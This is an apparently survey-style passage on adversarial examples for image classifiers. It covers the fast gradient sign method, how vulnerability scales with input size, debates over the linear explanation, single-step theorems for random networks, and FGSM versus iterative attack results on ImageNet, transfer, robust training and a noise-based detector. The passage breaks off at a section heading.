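If random noise rarely lines up with the weights, training on noisy images should not protect a network from the sign step. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test with two maxout networks, one trained with random changes of exactly ±ε to each pixel and the other with random changes anywhere between −ε and ε. The sign step caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, close to the 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

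### How the effect grows with image size

If the average size m of the weights stays the same, the effect εmn grows in proportion to the number of inputs n. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as one of 32 by 32, so the same step should move the score 49 times as far. But networks usually start training with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to n, which keeps the outputs on a steady scale. The average size of the weights is then roughly proportional to 1/√n, so the effect grows only as √n.

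| Image size | Inputs (n) | Effect if weights are 0.01 | Effect if weights are 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 10.5 | 2.7 |
| Growth | 49 times | 49 times | 7 times |

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* gives this correction and extends it from a single weighted sum to deep networks. It proves that in ReLU networks with standard random weights, the sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss grows as √n, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The theorems cover fully connected and convolutional networks but not residual networks such as ResNet.

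Theorems about random weights may not hold after training, so the same researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side. They did this by copying pixels, which adds inputs but no information. The sum of the absolute derivatives still grew as √n. Networks trained on larger images were easier to attack, although their accuracy on clean images was the same. Results were similar for 12 broad classes made from ImageNet photographs, which the researchers shrank from 256 pixels per side. These tests used iterative attacks.

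Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the effect of the step must be compared with the size of the clean score, w · x. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image grows, the clean score also grows in proportion to n. The step then changes the score by the same fraction as before, so the larger image is no easier to attack.

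An experiment on MNIST 3s and 7s compared a linear classifier trained on the original 28 by 28 images with one trained on versions enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making 99% of the digits misclassified required a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, that is about 42 and 40 grey levels per pixel, so multiplying the number of inputs by 51 barely changed the amount needed per pixel.

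These results and the CIFAR-10 experiment can both be right, although they seem to conflict. An attack succeeds when ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| is large compared with the clean score, so success depends on how well the weights match the image. In the MNIST classifiers, the weights look like an average 3 minus an average 7. Many terms of w · x therefore have the same sign, and the clean score grows with n about as fast as the effect of the step. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, most of the terms cancel. The clean score then grows only as √n times the average weight magnitude, and the effect of the step relative to the clean score grows as √n. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes neither comparison.

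With modern networks and real photographs, larger images seem easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes to between 64 and 400 pixels per side. They trained 192 networks, each at a single resolution, and used an iterative attack to find the smallest change that fooled each one. The change needed to fool the networks on 90% of the images generally fell as the resolution rose.

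One example is an EfficientNet, a type of convolutional network, trained on JPEG-compressed pictures of seeds. The typical change per pixel value needed to make it misclassify a picture fell from about 1.4 grey levels at 64 pixels per side to 0.7 at 400. If vulnerability had grown in proportion to √n, the change would have fallen by a factor of 6.25 instead of about 2. Image size therefore affected this network more than the MNIST classifiers, where it made no difference, but less than it affects a network with random weights.

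### Whether the gradient predicts the flip

The linear explanation combines two claims. The first is that a linear approximation at the clean image predicts how a full step will change the output. The second is that networks are vulnerable because they are linear. The first could be true without the second, because something other than linearity could explain why the gradient is so large.

Luo, Boix and colleagues tested the prediction on ImageNet with AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), using both L-BFGS and sign perturbations. If a network were linear everywhere, the true class's score before softmax for the altered image would equal its score for the clean image plus its score for the perturbation alone. They found no such relationship, which is consistent with GoogLeNet classifying the panda perturbation alone as a nematode.

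Near the clean image, however, the scores followed a roughly straight line. Luo and colleagues took the smallest perturbation that caused a misclassification and drew a line from the clean score to the score at twice that perturbation. The score at the original perturbation was close to this line. The approximation errors were orders of magnitude smaller than when they treated the network as linear everywhere.

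The perturbation's location also mattered. When they kept only the part inside the box around the labelled object, accuracy fell nearly as much as with the full perturbation. When they kept only the part in the background, accuracy stayed about 40 percentage points higher. They suggested that a network responds linearly where it recognises an object, because the ReLUs there are active and pass changes on. As the perturbation grows, more ReLUs switch off and the score stops changing at the same rate, which may partly explain why the attack's success levels off at larger values of ε.

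*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* provides indirect support from experiments on convolutional networks, which were trained on CIFAR-10 with several methods and attacked with changes of up to 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 grey levels. Networks with the same average gradient size were almost equally vulnerable, regardless of training method. Although the attack took several steps, the gradient at the clean image was enough to predict how well it would work.

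Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network is exactly linear within small regions of the input space, and its gradient changes only at the borders between these regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur developed an algorithm that finds every border along a straight line between two images. They applied it to MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, following the line from each clean image to an FGSM image that changed the prediction.

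The lines crossed many borders between regions. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the FGSM direction had a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a random direction. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so the difference was not large for every image. Crossing a border matters little if the gradient stays about the same, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradients along the line. They found an average difference of more than 250% and concluded that this falsified the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

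That conclusion is too strong if the question is whether the step will change the prediction. The gain in loss depends only on the sum of the derivatives along the step, and large changes in separate derivatives can cancel. Suppose the clean image has two pixel values, each with a derivative of 1, so the sign step raises both. If the derivatives change to 3.5 and −1.5 partway along, each has changed by 250%, but their sum is still 2 and the loss keeps rising at the same rate. The experiment does show that these networks are not strictly linear.

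In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images for the closest point on the boundary where the prediction changes, then for the closest in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. In an ordinary network, the changes needed to reach it were hard to notice even in the fiftieth direction. This supports the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples fill broad, continuous regions. But the boundary was also more curved in these directions than in random ones, so a flat approximation of it is least accurate in the directions where an attacker would use it.

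Iterative attacks are another way to measure the loss's curvature. If the loss were exactly linear, its derivatives would never change sign, and an attack with many small steps would end at the same image as FGSM. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites the greater success of iterative attacks as evidence that local non-linearity is a critical factor. This is evidence against the linear approximation finding the best attack, but the approximation could still be good enough to change many predictions.

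### Single steps on random networks

In a network with many inputs and random weights, as before training, a single gradient step almost always changes the prediction. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved this in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* for a network with one hidden layer and a single output score, whose sign gives one of two classes.

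They scaled the n input values to a typical size of 1, which makes the Euclidean length of the whole image √n. The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The score has a typical size of about 1, however many inputs there are.
2. The Euclidean length of its gradient is also about 1.
3. The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √n.

A short step along the gradient changes the score by about the step's length times the gradient's length. A step of length about 1 is therefore enough to take the score past zero. The length of an image with 150,528 values is on the order of √150,528, or about 388, so the step is about 1/388 as long as the image, up to a constant factor. The step is too short to reach the more distant regions where the network may behave in complicated ways.

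The theorem measures distance by Euclidean length, so it uses a step along the gradient itself, but the same reasoning applies to FGSM. If the score and the length of the gradient are both exactly 1 and the derivatives follow a bell curve, the absolute values of the derivatives add up to about 310. A sign step with ε = 1/310, or about 0.003, then brings the score to zero while changing each input value by about 0.3% of the typical size of an input value.

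Later work removed several restrictions of the original theorem, which does not cover networks whose width grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers. But they found that if the number of layers grows fast enough with the number of inputs, a random network gives nearly the same output for every image, and no small change can flip its prediction.

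In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) dropped the limit on width and allowed a wide range of activation functions, the simple functions that units apply to their weighted sums. Earlier proofs had shown that the network is nearly linear in every direction around the image. Montanari and Wu proved this only along the gradient, which is all that a single step needs. Large changes elsewhere in the gradient, like those Sotoudeh and Thakur measured, therefore do not necessarily stop the attack.

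These results cover fully connected networks, but many image classifiers are convolutional. They apply the same weights at every position in the image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that one gradient step changes the prediction of a random convolutional network with a probability of at least 95%. The step is close to the shortest that could work. Earlier work had shown only that larger changes with this effect exist, not how to find them. The new proof requires a fixed number of layers, a limited increase in width from one layer to the next, and smooth activation functions, which excludes the ordinary ReLU. Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to work for ReLU too.

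The theorems show that networks can be vulnerable to a single step before training begins, without any flaw in the training data, although a random network's mistakes mean little in themselves because it cannot recognise anything. Ordinary training does not directly penalise large input gradients, so it won't necessarily remove this vulnerability. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear, but the experiments with enlarged CIFAR-10 images suggest that at least the growth with √n persists after training.

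### Whether linearity is the cause

Linearity alone does not make a classifier vulnerable to small changes. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of 100 by 100 images in which the left half was random noise and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to separate them perfectly, with weights close to zero on the left and roughly equal weights on the right. Changing its prediction requires turning the right half past mid-grey, which a person would see at once. The changes to the 5,000 pixels on the right do add up, as in the linear explanation, but the evidence for the correct class adds up across the same pixels, so a small change to each is not enough to outweigh it.

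They also questioned whether the MNIST results show the same phenomenon as the panda example. The perturbation for a linear MNIST classifier is visible, and its broad shapes resemble the difference between a 3 and a 7, while the perturbation for GoogLeNet is invisible and looks like fine-grained noise. If linearity explained both, it should also explain why deep networks fail under much smaller changes.

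"A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples" (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) proposes that the boundary between classes can tilt until it lies very close to the images. Real photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. A classifier can have large weights in directions in which the photographs hardly vary, and these weights tilt the boundary without causing more mistakes on the photographs.

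Suppose each image has two features, a and b, where a is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and b is always 0. A classifier that checks the sign of a + kb is right about every image, whatever the value of k. But the shortest change that flips its prediction has a Euclidean length of 1/√(1 + k²), which is 1 when k is 0 and only about 0.1 when k is 10. The length shrinks because increasing k tilts the decision boundary towards the images. Linear classifiers that are equally accurate on clean images can therefore differ greatly in how easily they are fooled. Tanay and Griffin found that stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, reduced this tilt in linear classifiers.

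Networks trained to resist attacks tend to be more linear than ordinary networks, which is further evidence against linearity as the cause of the sensitivity. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that these networks had up to five times fewer linear regions over the same distance, and Paiton and colleagues found that their decision boundaries were flatter and further from the images. A network can therefore be both more linear and more robust if its gradient is small. The sensitivity depends on the size of the gradient, and linearity explains why a single step is enough to exploit it.

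This does not explain why the gradients are so large. One family of theories attributes vulnerability to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If the images of each class spread smoothly over such a space, most of them must lie close to a decision boundary for any classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes do not spread out this way. The volume they occupy shrinks at least exponentially as the number of input dimensions grows, so the result has no useful implications for them. Montanari and Wu add that such theories explain why adversarial examples are common, but not why a method as simple as FGSM finds them.

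Other researchers look for the cause in what networks learn. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and a small change to one disturbs others. In small artificial models, reducing this overlap made the models more robust, and training for robustness reduced the overlap. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they tested only the effect of robustness training on the overlap. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* instead argues that networks are vulnerable because the set of images they assign to a class has far too many dimensions. Gorton and Lewis wrote that researchers had still not agreed on the fundamental mechanism.

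## How often one step fools ImageNet classifiers

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues published the first large measurements in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They attacked Inception v3, then among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, on all 50,000 validation images, with step sizes (ε) from 2 to 128 grey levels. The smallest step halved top-1 accuracy and cut top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Accuracy dropped little further up to ε = 32, then fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128.

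A step of 128 grey levels is half of the full range, and people cannot recognise the resulting pictures either. A classifier's errors at such large steps are therefore not evidence that it is sensitive to small changes. The researchers limited their later experiments to steps of at most 16 grey levels, at which people notice slight noise or nothing.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues report that Inception v3 has a top-1 error of about 63–69% under FGSM for ε from 2 to 32. The model misclassifies about 22% of the validation images without any attack, so FGSM did not cause all of these errors. The table gives the network's top-1 accuracy under two one-step attacks and two iterative ones.

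| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The FGSM row comes from a less-trained copy of the network, which may be why its error rates are slightly below the 63–69% range. At ε = 2, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 40.7%, so one step turned at least 47% of the correct predictions into errors. With a step eight times as large (ε = 16), that minimum rose only to 52%.

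### Why a longer step adds little

The linear approximation predicts that the loss rises in proportion to ε. The actual rise depends on the derivatives along the whole path from the clean image to the altered one:

J(x + εs) − J(x) = ∫₀^ε Σᵢ sᵢ gᵢ(x + ts) dt

Here s is the pattern of signs that FGSM computes on the clean image, and gᵢ(x + ts) is the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel value i after the image has moved t grey levels along that pattern. At t = 0, every term in the sum raises the loss. As t grows, some derivatives change sign, and moving those pixel values further in the same direction lowers the loss.

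In the four-pixel example, the loss initially rises by 0.60 per grey level. Suppose this rate falls by 0.05 with each grey level the image moves.

| Step (grey levels) | Predicted gain in loss | Actual gain in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| 24 | 14.4 | 0 |

The prediction is good for a step of 2 grey levels but twice as high as it should be for a step of 12. Beyond 12, the loss starts to fall, and a step of 24 gains nothing.

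A larger step can correct a misclassification that a smaller step caused, and this happens with some real images. When the researchers took one step towards the least likely class, accuracy rose from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16. Both steps use the same signs, so apart from clipping, the larger step moves each image further along the same line. At least 2.3% of the images, or 1,150 of the 50,000, were therefore misclassified at ε = 8 but classified correctly at ε = 16.

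Within the same limit of 16 grey levels, the iterative least-likely class method left only 0.7% of the images correctly classified. Almost every image therefore has a misclassified version within that limit, so the plateau can't be explained by the remaining images being too hard to fool with such small changes. For many images, the gradient at the clean image does not point to a misclassified version.

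### One step against twenty

Kurakin and colleagues also compared the attacks on four networks, using 1,000 randomly chosen images and a limit of 16 grey levels. Two of the networks were copies of Inception v3 trained from different random starting weights, one was an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and one was the newer Inception v4. The ranges in the table cover all four networks, each attacked using its own gradients.

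| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 62–70% | 40–55% |
| Basic iterative | 20 | 73–79% | 70–76% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 20 | 99–100% | 94–97% |

The basic iterative method uses twenty times the computation of FGSM but raises top-1 error by only about ten percentage points. It raises top-5 error by more. On one of the Inception v3 copies, FGSM caused a top-1 error of 65% and a top-5 error of 46%, so for 19% of the images, the true class dropped from first place but stayed in the top five. Under the basic iterative attack on the same network, this happened for only 2% of the images. For the rest, the true class either fell out of the top five or remained first. This suggests that the attack made almost no progress on about a quarter of the images, rather than narrowly failing on them.

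The iterative least-likely class method, by contrast, failed on almost none. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible reason. The gradient of the untargeted loss raises the scores of all wrong classes at once, weighted by their probabilities, so the attack may not concentrate on any one class. A targeted loss concentrates the attack on one class, although another class may be easier to reach.

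However, untargeted iterative attacks sometimes exceed 73–79%. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), ten steps of 1.6 grey levels fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of 1,000 images, while a single FGSM step of 16 grey levels fooled it on 49.2%. Both figures include images that ResNet-50 would have misclassified anyway, so FGSM changed the result for fewer than half of the images.

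### Transfer to other networks

FGSM did better when Kurakin and colleagues tested the altered images on a different network from the one that supplied the gradient. They counted only images that the source network classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it. The transfer rate is the share of these images that the second network also misclassified.

| Attack | Transfer rate (top-1) | Transfer rate (top-5) |
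|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 47–59% | 36–51% |
| Basic iterative | 30–46% | 10–18% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 9–15% | 4–8% |

The most successful attack on the source network was therefore the least likely to transfer. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative methods overfit to the particular weights of the network they attack, because each new gradient lets the attack exploit finer details that another network may not share. They did not test this explanation.

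The gap is smaller when an attacker sends every altered image without first checking whether it fools the source network. The second network then misclassified 45–55% of the FGSM images and 40–51% of the images from the basic iterative method. FGSM fools the source network less often, which offsets much of its higher transfer rate. The error rate for the iterative least-likely class method was 27–35%, not far above such networks' error rate on clean images.

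Larger steps produce images that transfer better to other networks, even though they fool the source network only slightly more often. When Kurakin and colleagues raised ε from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled one copy of Inception v3 grew by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the other copy grew by more than 20%.

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues tested whether success on the source network always conflicts with transfer to other networks. They made all the altered images on ResNet-50, with ε = 16, and measured how often other networks misclassified them. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and combine information from all or many of them at once.

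| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Momentum iterative | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Enhanced momentum | 100.0% | 84.7% | 64.3% | 25.2% | 53.1% |

As in the 2016 results, the plain iterative attack fooled the source network on almost every image but transferred worse than FGSM. The momentum method adds each new gradient to a running total of the earlier ones and steps along the sign of the total, which keeps the direction steadier. The enhanced version also averages gradients from several nearby points. Both momentum methods fooled ResNet-50 on almost every image too, but they transferred better than FGSM to all four other networks.

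An attack can therefore be strong against its source model and still transfer well. The results fit the overfitting explanation, because averaging should remove details that matter only at one point. However, the benchmark does not test this explanation directly. FGSM transfers better than the plain iterative attack, but not better than iterative attacks in general.

### Differences between architectures

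Su, Zhang and colleagues compared 18 ImageNet models from seven families, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to NASNet (2017), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018). They attacked 1,000 validation images, excluding those a model already misclassified. Models of the same family were about equally easy to fool, even when they differed greatly in size. AlexNet, with about 60 million weights, was the hardest to fool, but the differences did not simply follow size. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper models were slightly harder to fool.

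Su and colleagues also found that more accurate models generally needed smaller changes. They measured the smallest max-norm change with which an iterative attack could produce a randomly chosen target class, then fitted a line to six of the models:

smallest change ≈ 0.029 × ln(top-1 error) + 0.062

The change is on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula gives a change of about 10 grey levels for AlexNet, which has an error of 43.1%, and about 3 for NASNet, which has an error of 17.3%. Halving a model's error lowers the expected change by about 5 grey levels. The formula describes the smallest change that an iterative attack can find, so it doesn't predict how often one step of fixed size will succeed.

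Targeted FGSM, which tries to make a classifier output a chosen class, succeeded less than 3% of the time in every setting that Su and colleagues tried, and larger steps lowered its success rate. A targeted iterative attack achieved good success rates on all 18 models with only ten steps.

The source network's architecture affected transfer the most. Images made with VGG-16 and VGG-19 fooled other models more often than images made with any other family of networks, perhaps because later networks build on VGG's simple design. Transfer was also one-sided in one test with an iterative attack, where images made on VGG-16 often fooled Inception-v2, but images made on Inception-v2 did not transfer well to VGG.

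Kurakin and colleagues varied one architecture at a time, which separates the effect of size from other design differences. Adding two blocks of layers to Inception v3 raised its accuracy under the one-step least-likely class attack by 2–3 percentage points. When they instead varied the width of every layer from half to twice the usual number of filters, networks of intermediate width were the most robust.

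A later experiment in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2023) produced much higher error rates on ready-made versions of ResNet-34, GoogLeNet and DenseNet-161.

| Network | Clean top-1 error | Error at ε = 0.01 | Error at ε = 0.02 | Highest error for ε up to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 19.1% | 83.4% | 93.6% | 97.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 25.3% | 82.8% | 91.1% | 95.5% |
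| DenseNet-161 | 15.1% | 79.1% | 90.1% | 94.4% |

These step sizes are smaller than they look. Sen and Dasgupta equate ε = 0.02 with about one grey level, though it would be about five if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. Their figure makes sense if they added the step after dividing the pixel values by their standard deviation. In that case, ε = 0.06, the step size at which ResNet-34 first reached 97% error, would be about 3.4 grey levels.

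The sample also seems smaller than Sen and Dasgupta suggest. They say the clean results cover the whole ImageNet dataset, but every error rate they report is a multiple of 0.02%, or one image in 5,000. The images may also have been easier than average, since DenseNet-161's clean error is 15.1%, compared with 22.2% implied by the accuracy they quote from earlier work.

Neither point explains why ResNet-34 failed so much more often than Inception v3. A step of about one grey level caused 93.6% error on ResNet-34, while steps of 2 to 32 grey levels caused 63–69% on Inception v3. An easier sample should have lowered the error on ResNet-34. The cause must lie in the networks, their training or the software, and neither experiment shows which. GoogLeNet is the first network of the Inception family, so belonging to that family does not protect a network.

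The error rates also don't show how close some results were. Sen and Dasgupta examined four pictures of fish and sharks, each classified by all three networks. At ε = 0.02, only one of the twelve predictions remained correct. GoogLeNet still ranked "goldfish" first, but with a probability of 5.5%, down from 96.2%.

### Vision transformers and newer networks

The networks in these older comparisons date from 2012 to 2017, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest. Two recent papers give FGSM results for vision transformers. *Protego*, a paper mainly about detecting attacks, tests transformers with two patch sizes and a small model called DeiT-Tiny. The number in a name such as ViT-B/16 is the patch width in pixels. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) compares two transformers with two ResNets.

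The iterative attack in both papers is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works like the basic iterative method but usually starts from a random point within the limit. The last column shows the minimum share of correct predictions that FGSM changed to incorrect ones.

| Experiment | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Correct predictions lost to FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
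| Protego | ViT-B/16 | 79.3% | 39.8% | 4.1% | 50% |
| Protego | ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 32.7% | 5.1% | 57% |
| Protego | DeiT-Tiny | 72.3% | 25.9% | 0.9% | 64% |
| Evans | ResNet-18 | 67.3% | 15.5% | 0.01% | 77% |
| Evans | ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 52.5% | 9.7% | 35% |
| Evans | ViT-B/16 | 80.0% | 46.8% | 5.1% | 42% |
| Evans | ViT-L/16 | 78.8% | 48.2% | 6.3% | 39% |

*Protego* (2025) used a step of 0.0625, or about 16 grey levels if the inputs run from 0 to 1. The three transformers lost between 50% and 64% of their correct predictions. Inception v3, a convolutional network from 2015, lost at least 52% at ε = 16, so by this measure the transformers were no safer from a single step.

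The step size in the other experiment is uncertain. Evans and colleagues list ε = 0.01 but report a signal-to-noise ratio of about 14 decibels for the ImageNet pictures. Changing every value by 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale would give 40 decibels, and 14 decibels would require a change of about 0.19, or nearly 50 grey levels. Either the step was larger than stated, or they measured the distortion on a different scale. Their results are therefore more useful for comparing the four networks with each other than with networks in other papers.

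In that comparison, ResNet-50 kept more of its accuracy than either transformer, while ResNet-18 lost the most, so architecture does not determine how much accuracy a model loses. ResNet-50 is also the more accurate of the two ResNets, which seems to contradict the trade-off that Su and colleagues found. But Su and colleagues measured the smallest change an iterative attack needed, while Evans and colleagues measured accuracy after one fixed step. Training may matter too. This ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 80.1%, well above the 75.6% of the closest model in the 2018 study, which suggests that its developers used a newer training method.

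FGSM alone makes all of these networks look more robust than they are. In the *Protego* experiment, ViT-B/16 kept about 40% accuracy under FGSM, but only 4% when the attack took ten steps within the same limit. A network can have high accuracy under FGSM just because the first gradient doesn't point toward a misclassified image, even though there are some nearby in other directions.

### Robustly trained models

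Some developers train networks on attacked images to keep the networks accurate under attack. Researchers now usually test such models with many-step attacks, including AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank ImageNet models, with pixel changes limited to 4 grey levels.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for a robustly trained ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network design from 2022. On 1,000 validation images, it was 78.8% accurate without an attack, 61.7% under 100 steps of PGD and 60.1% under AutoAttack. An ordinary ViT-B/16 has similar clean accuracy but was only 4–5% accurate under far shorter PGD attacks, although the perturbation limits and images differed.

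FGSM is likely to leave a robustly trained model with somewhat higher accuracy than AutoAttack. Evans and colleagues compared the two attacks on six such models for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a limit of 8 grey levels. Accuracy under FGSM was between 38.7% and 55.5%, only 4 to 6 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack. For their ordinary ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the gap was 41 points, although the doubtful step size makes that figure less certain. A single step may therefore come much closer to measuring the worst case for robustly trained models than it does for the ordinary model. This fits the earlier finding that the loss of robustly trained models is closer to linear, so the first gradient stays useful farther from the original image.

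FGSM is still useful for quick comparisons because it is fast. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ranked 14 models with FGSM in 19.4 seconds, using ten images per model. AutoAttack took 5.4 hours for a single model and 1,000 images. That is about 0.14 seconds per image for FGSM and 19 seconds for AutoAttack.

### The noise that one step leaves

FGSM and iterative attacks with the same max-norm limit can leave different amounts of noise. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, measured the difference on a standard test photograph of peppers. Before the attack, SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet classifier, predicted "bell pepper" with 41% probability. One FGSM step of 16 grey levels changed the prediction to "doormat". Twenty steps of PGD within the same limit changed it to "maraca", with close to 100% probability.

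The detector does not use the classifier at all. It converts the picture to greyscale and computes a single number:

T = (sum of squared differences between nearby pixels) / (sum of squared pixel values)

This is a simplified form. Corbino estimates the differences with more accurate formulas that can combine several pixels. In a natural photograph, large differences occur mainly at the edges of objects. An FGSM perturbation adds differences everywhere, because its signs vary almost at random from one pixel to the next.

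| Change to the photograph | T compared with the clean photograph |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.1 to 5.0 times |
| PGD | 1.9 to 2.2 times |
| Smooth wave with the same maximum change | 0.99 times |

Suppose two neighbouring pixels both have a value of 100. FGSM might move one to 116 and the other to 84, a difference of 32. An iterative attack might also move the first to 116, but move the second down and then partly back up to 96. The difference is then 20, and its square is 400 instead of 1,024. The smooth wave also changes pixels by up to 16 grey levels, but it moves neighbouring pixels by almost the same amount, so it adds almost no difference between them.

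FGSM left more noise than PGD, under which many pixel values end up less than ε from where they started. PGD also made the classifier nearly certain of the wrong class, while FGSM produced a less confident error. Kurakin and colleagues saw a similar difference in noise on ImageNet at larger perturbation limits, where FGSM destroyed the content of the images and the iterative methods did not.

The detector's results come from one photograph and one network, so they do not show how often it would raise a false alarm. A clean picture of grass or gravel also has large differences between neighbouring pixels, and its T could be higher than the T of the attacked photograph of peppers. Corbino proposes setting the alarm threshold from a collection of clean images, and notes that an attacker who knows about the detector could keep T low by accepting a lower success rate or a larger maximum change.

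## Why the runner-up class often takes over

The FGSM formula uses the true class but no target class, so one step could change the predicted label from husky to Eskimo dog, container ship or any of the other 997 wrong classes. The runner-up class often becomes the new prediction, though not always. Its score starts closest to the true class's score, and it influences the direction of the step more than the score of any other wrong class.

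Several papers state the formula that splits the loss gradient by class. The rule for which class wins and the numerical examples based on it are derived from that formula and the linear approximation, not from experiments.

### One direction for each wrong class

Suppose the classifier is right about the clean image, so the true class y is also the original class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the input gradient as:

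∇J = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{j≠y} p_j ∇z_j

Here ∇z_j holds the derivative of class j's score with respect to each pixel value. A step along ∇J lowers the score of the original class and raises the score of each wrong class in proportion to its probability. The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, so the first term can be divided among them:

∇J = Σ_{j≠y} p_j (∇z_j − ∇z_y) = Σ_{j≠y} p_j d_j

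The direction d_j = ∇z_j − ∇z_y shows how each pixel value affects the difference between class j's score and the original class's score. Moving the image along d_j narrows the margin between the two scores.

Let q_j = p_j / (1 − p_y) be class j's share of the probability that the original class leaves over. These shares add up to 1, and the gradient becomes:

∇J = (1 − p_y) Σ_{j≠y} q_j d_j

The sum is now a weighted average of the directions. The factor 1 − p_y is positive, so it doesn't change the sign of any derivative. FGSM therefore moves the image along s = sign(Σ q_j d_j).

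| Class | Score | Probability | Share of the remainder (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian husky (original) | 5 | 0.867 | |
| Eskimo dog | 3 | 0.117 | 0.881 |
| Container ship | 1 | 0.016 | 0.119 |

The shares depend only on the scores of the wrong classes. If the husky's score were 10 instead of 5, its probability would be 0.999, but the Eskimo dog would still have 88.1% of the remainder. If the score gradients were unchanged, FGSM would step in the same direction, though a more confident prediction takes a larger step to overturn.

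Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, reach an equivalent result by another route. They define a "soft logit margin loss":

log Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j) − z_y

They prove that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is 1 − p_y times the gradient of this loss, so FGSM produces the same image with either one. The first term of this loss is a smooth approximation of the highest wrong score. For the husky photograph, the term is 3.13 and the highest wrong score is 3. The difference is at most log(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. On ImageNet, this maximum is 6.9 and occurs when all 999 wrong classes have the same score.

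### The runner-up's two advantages

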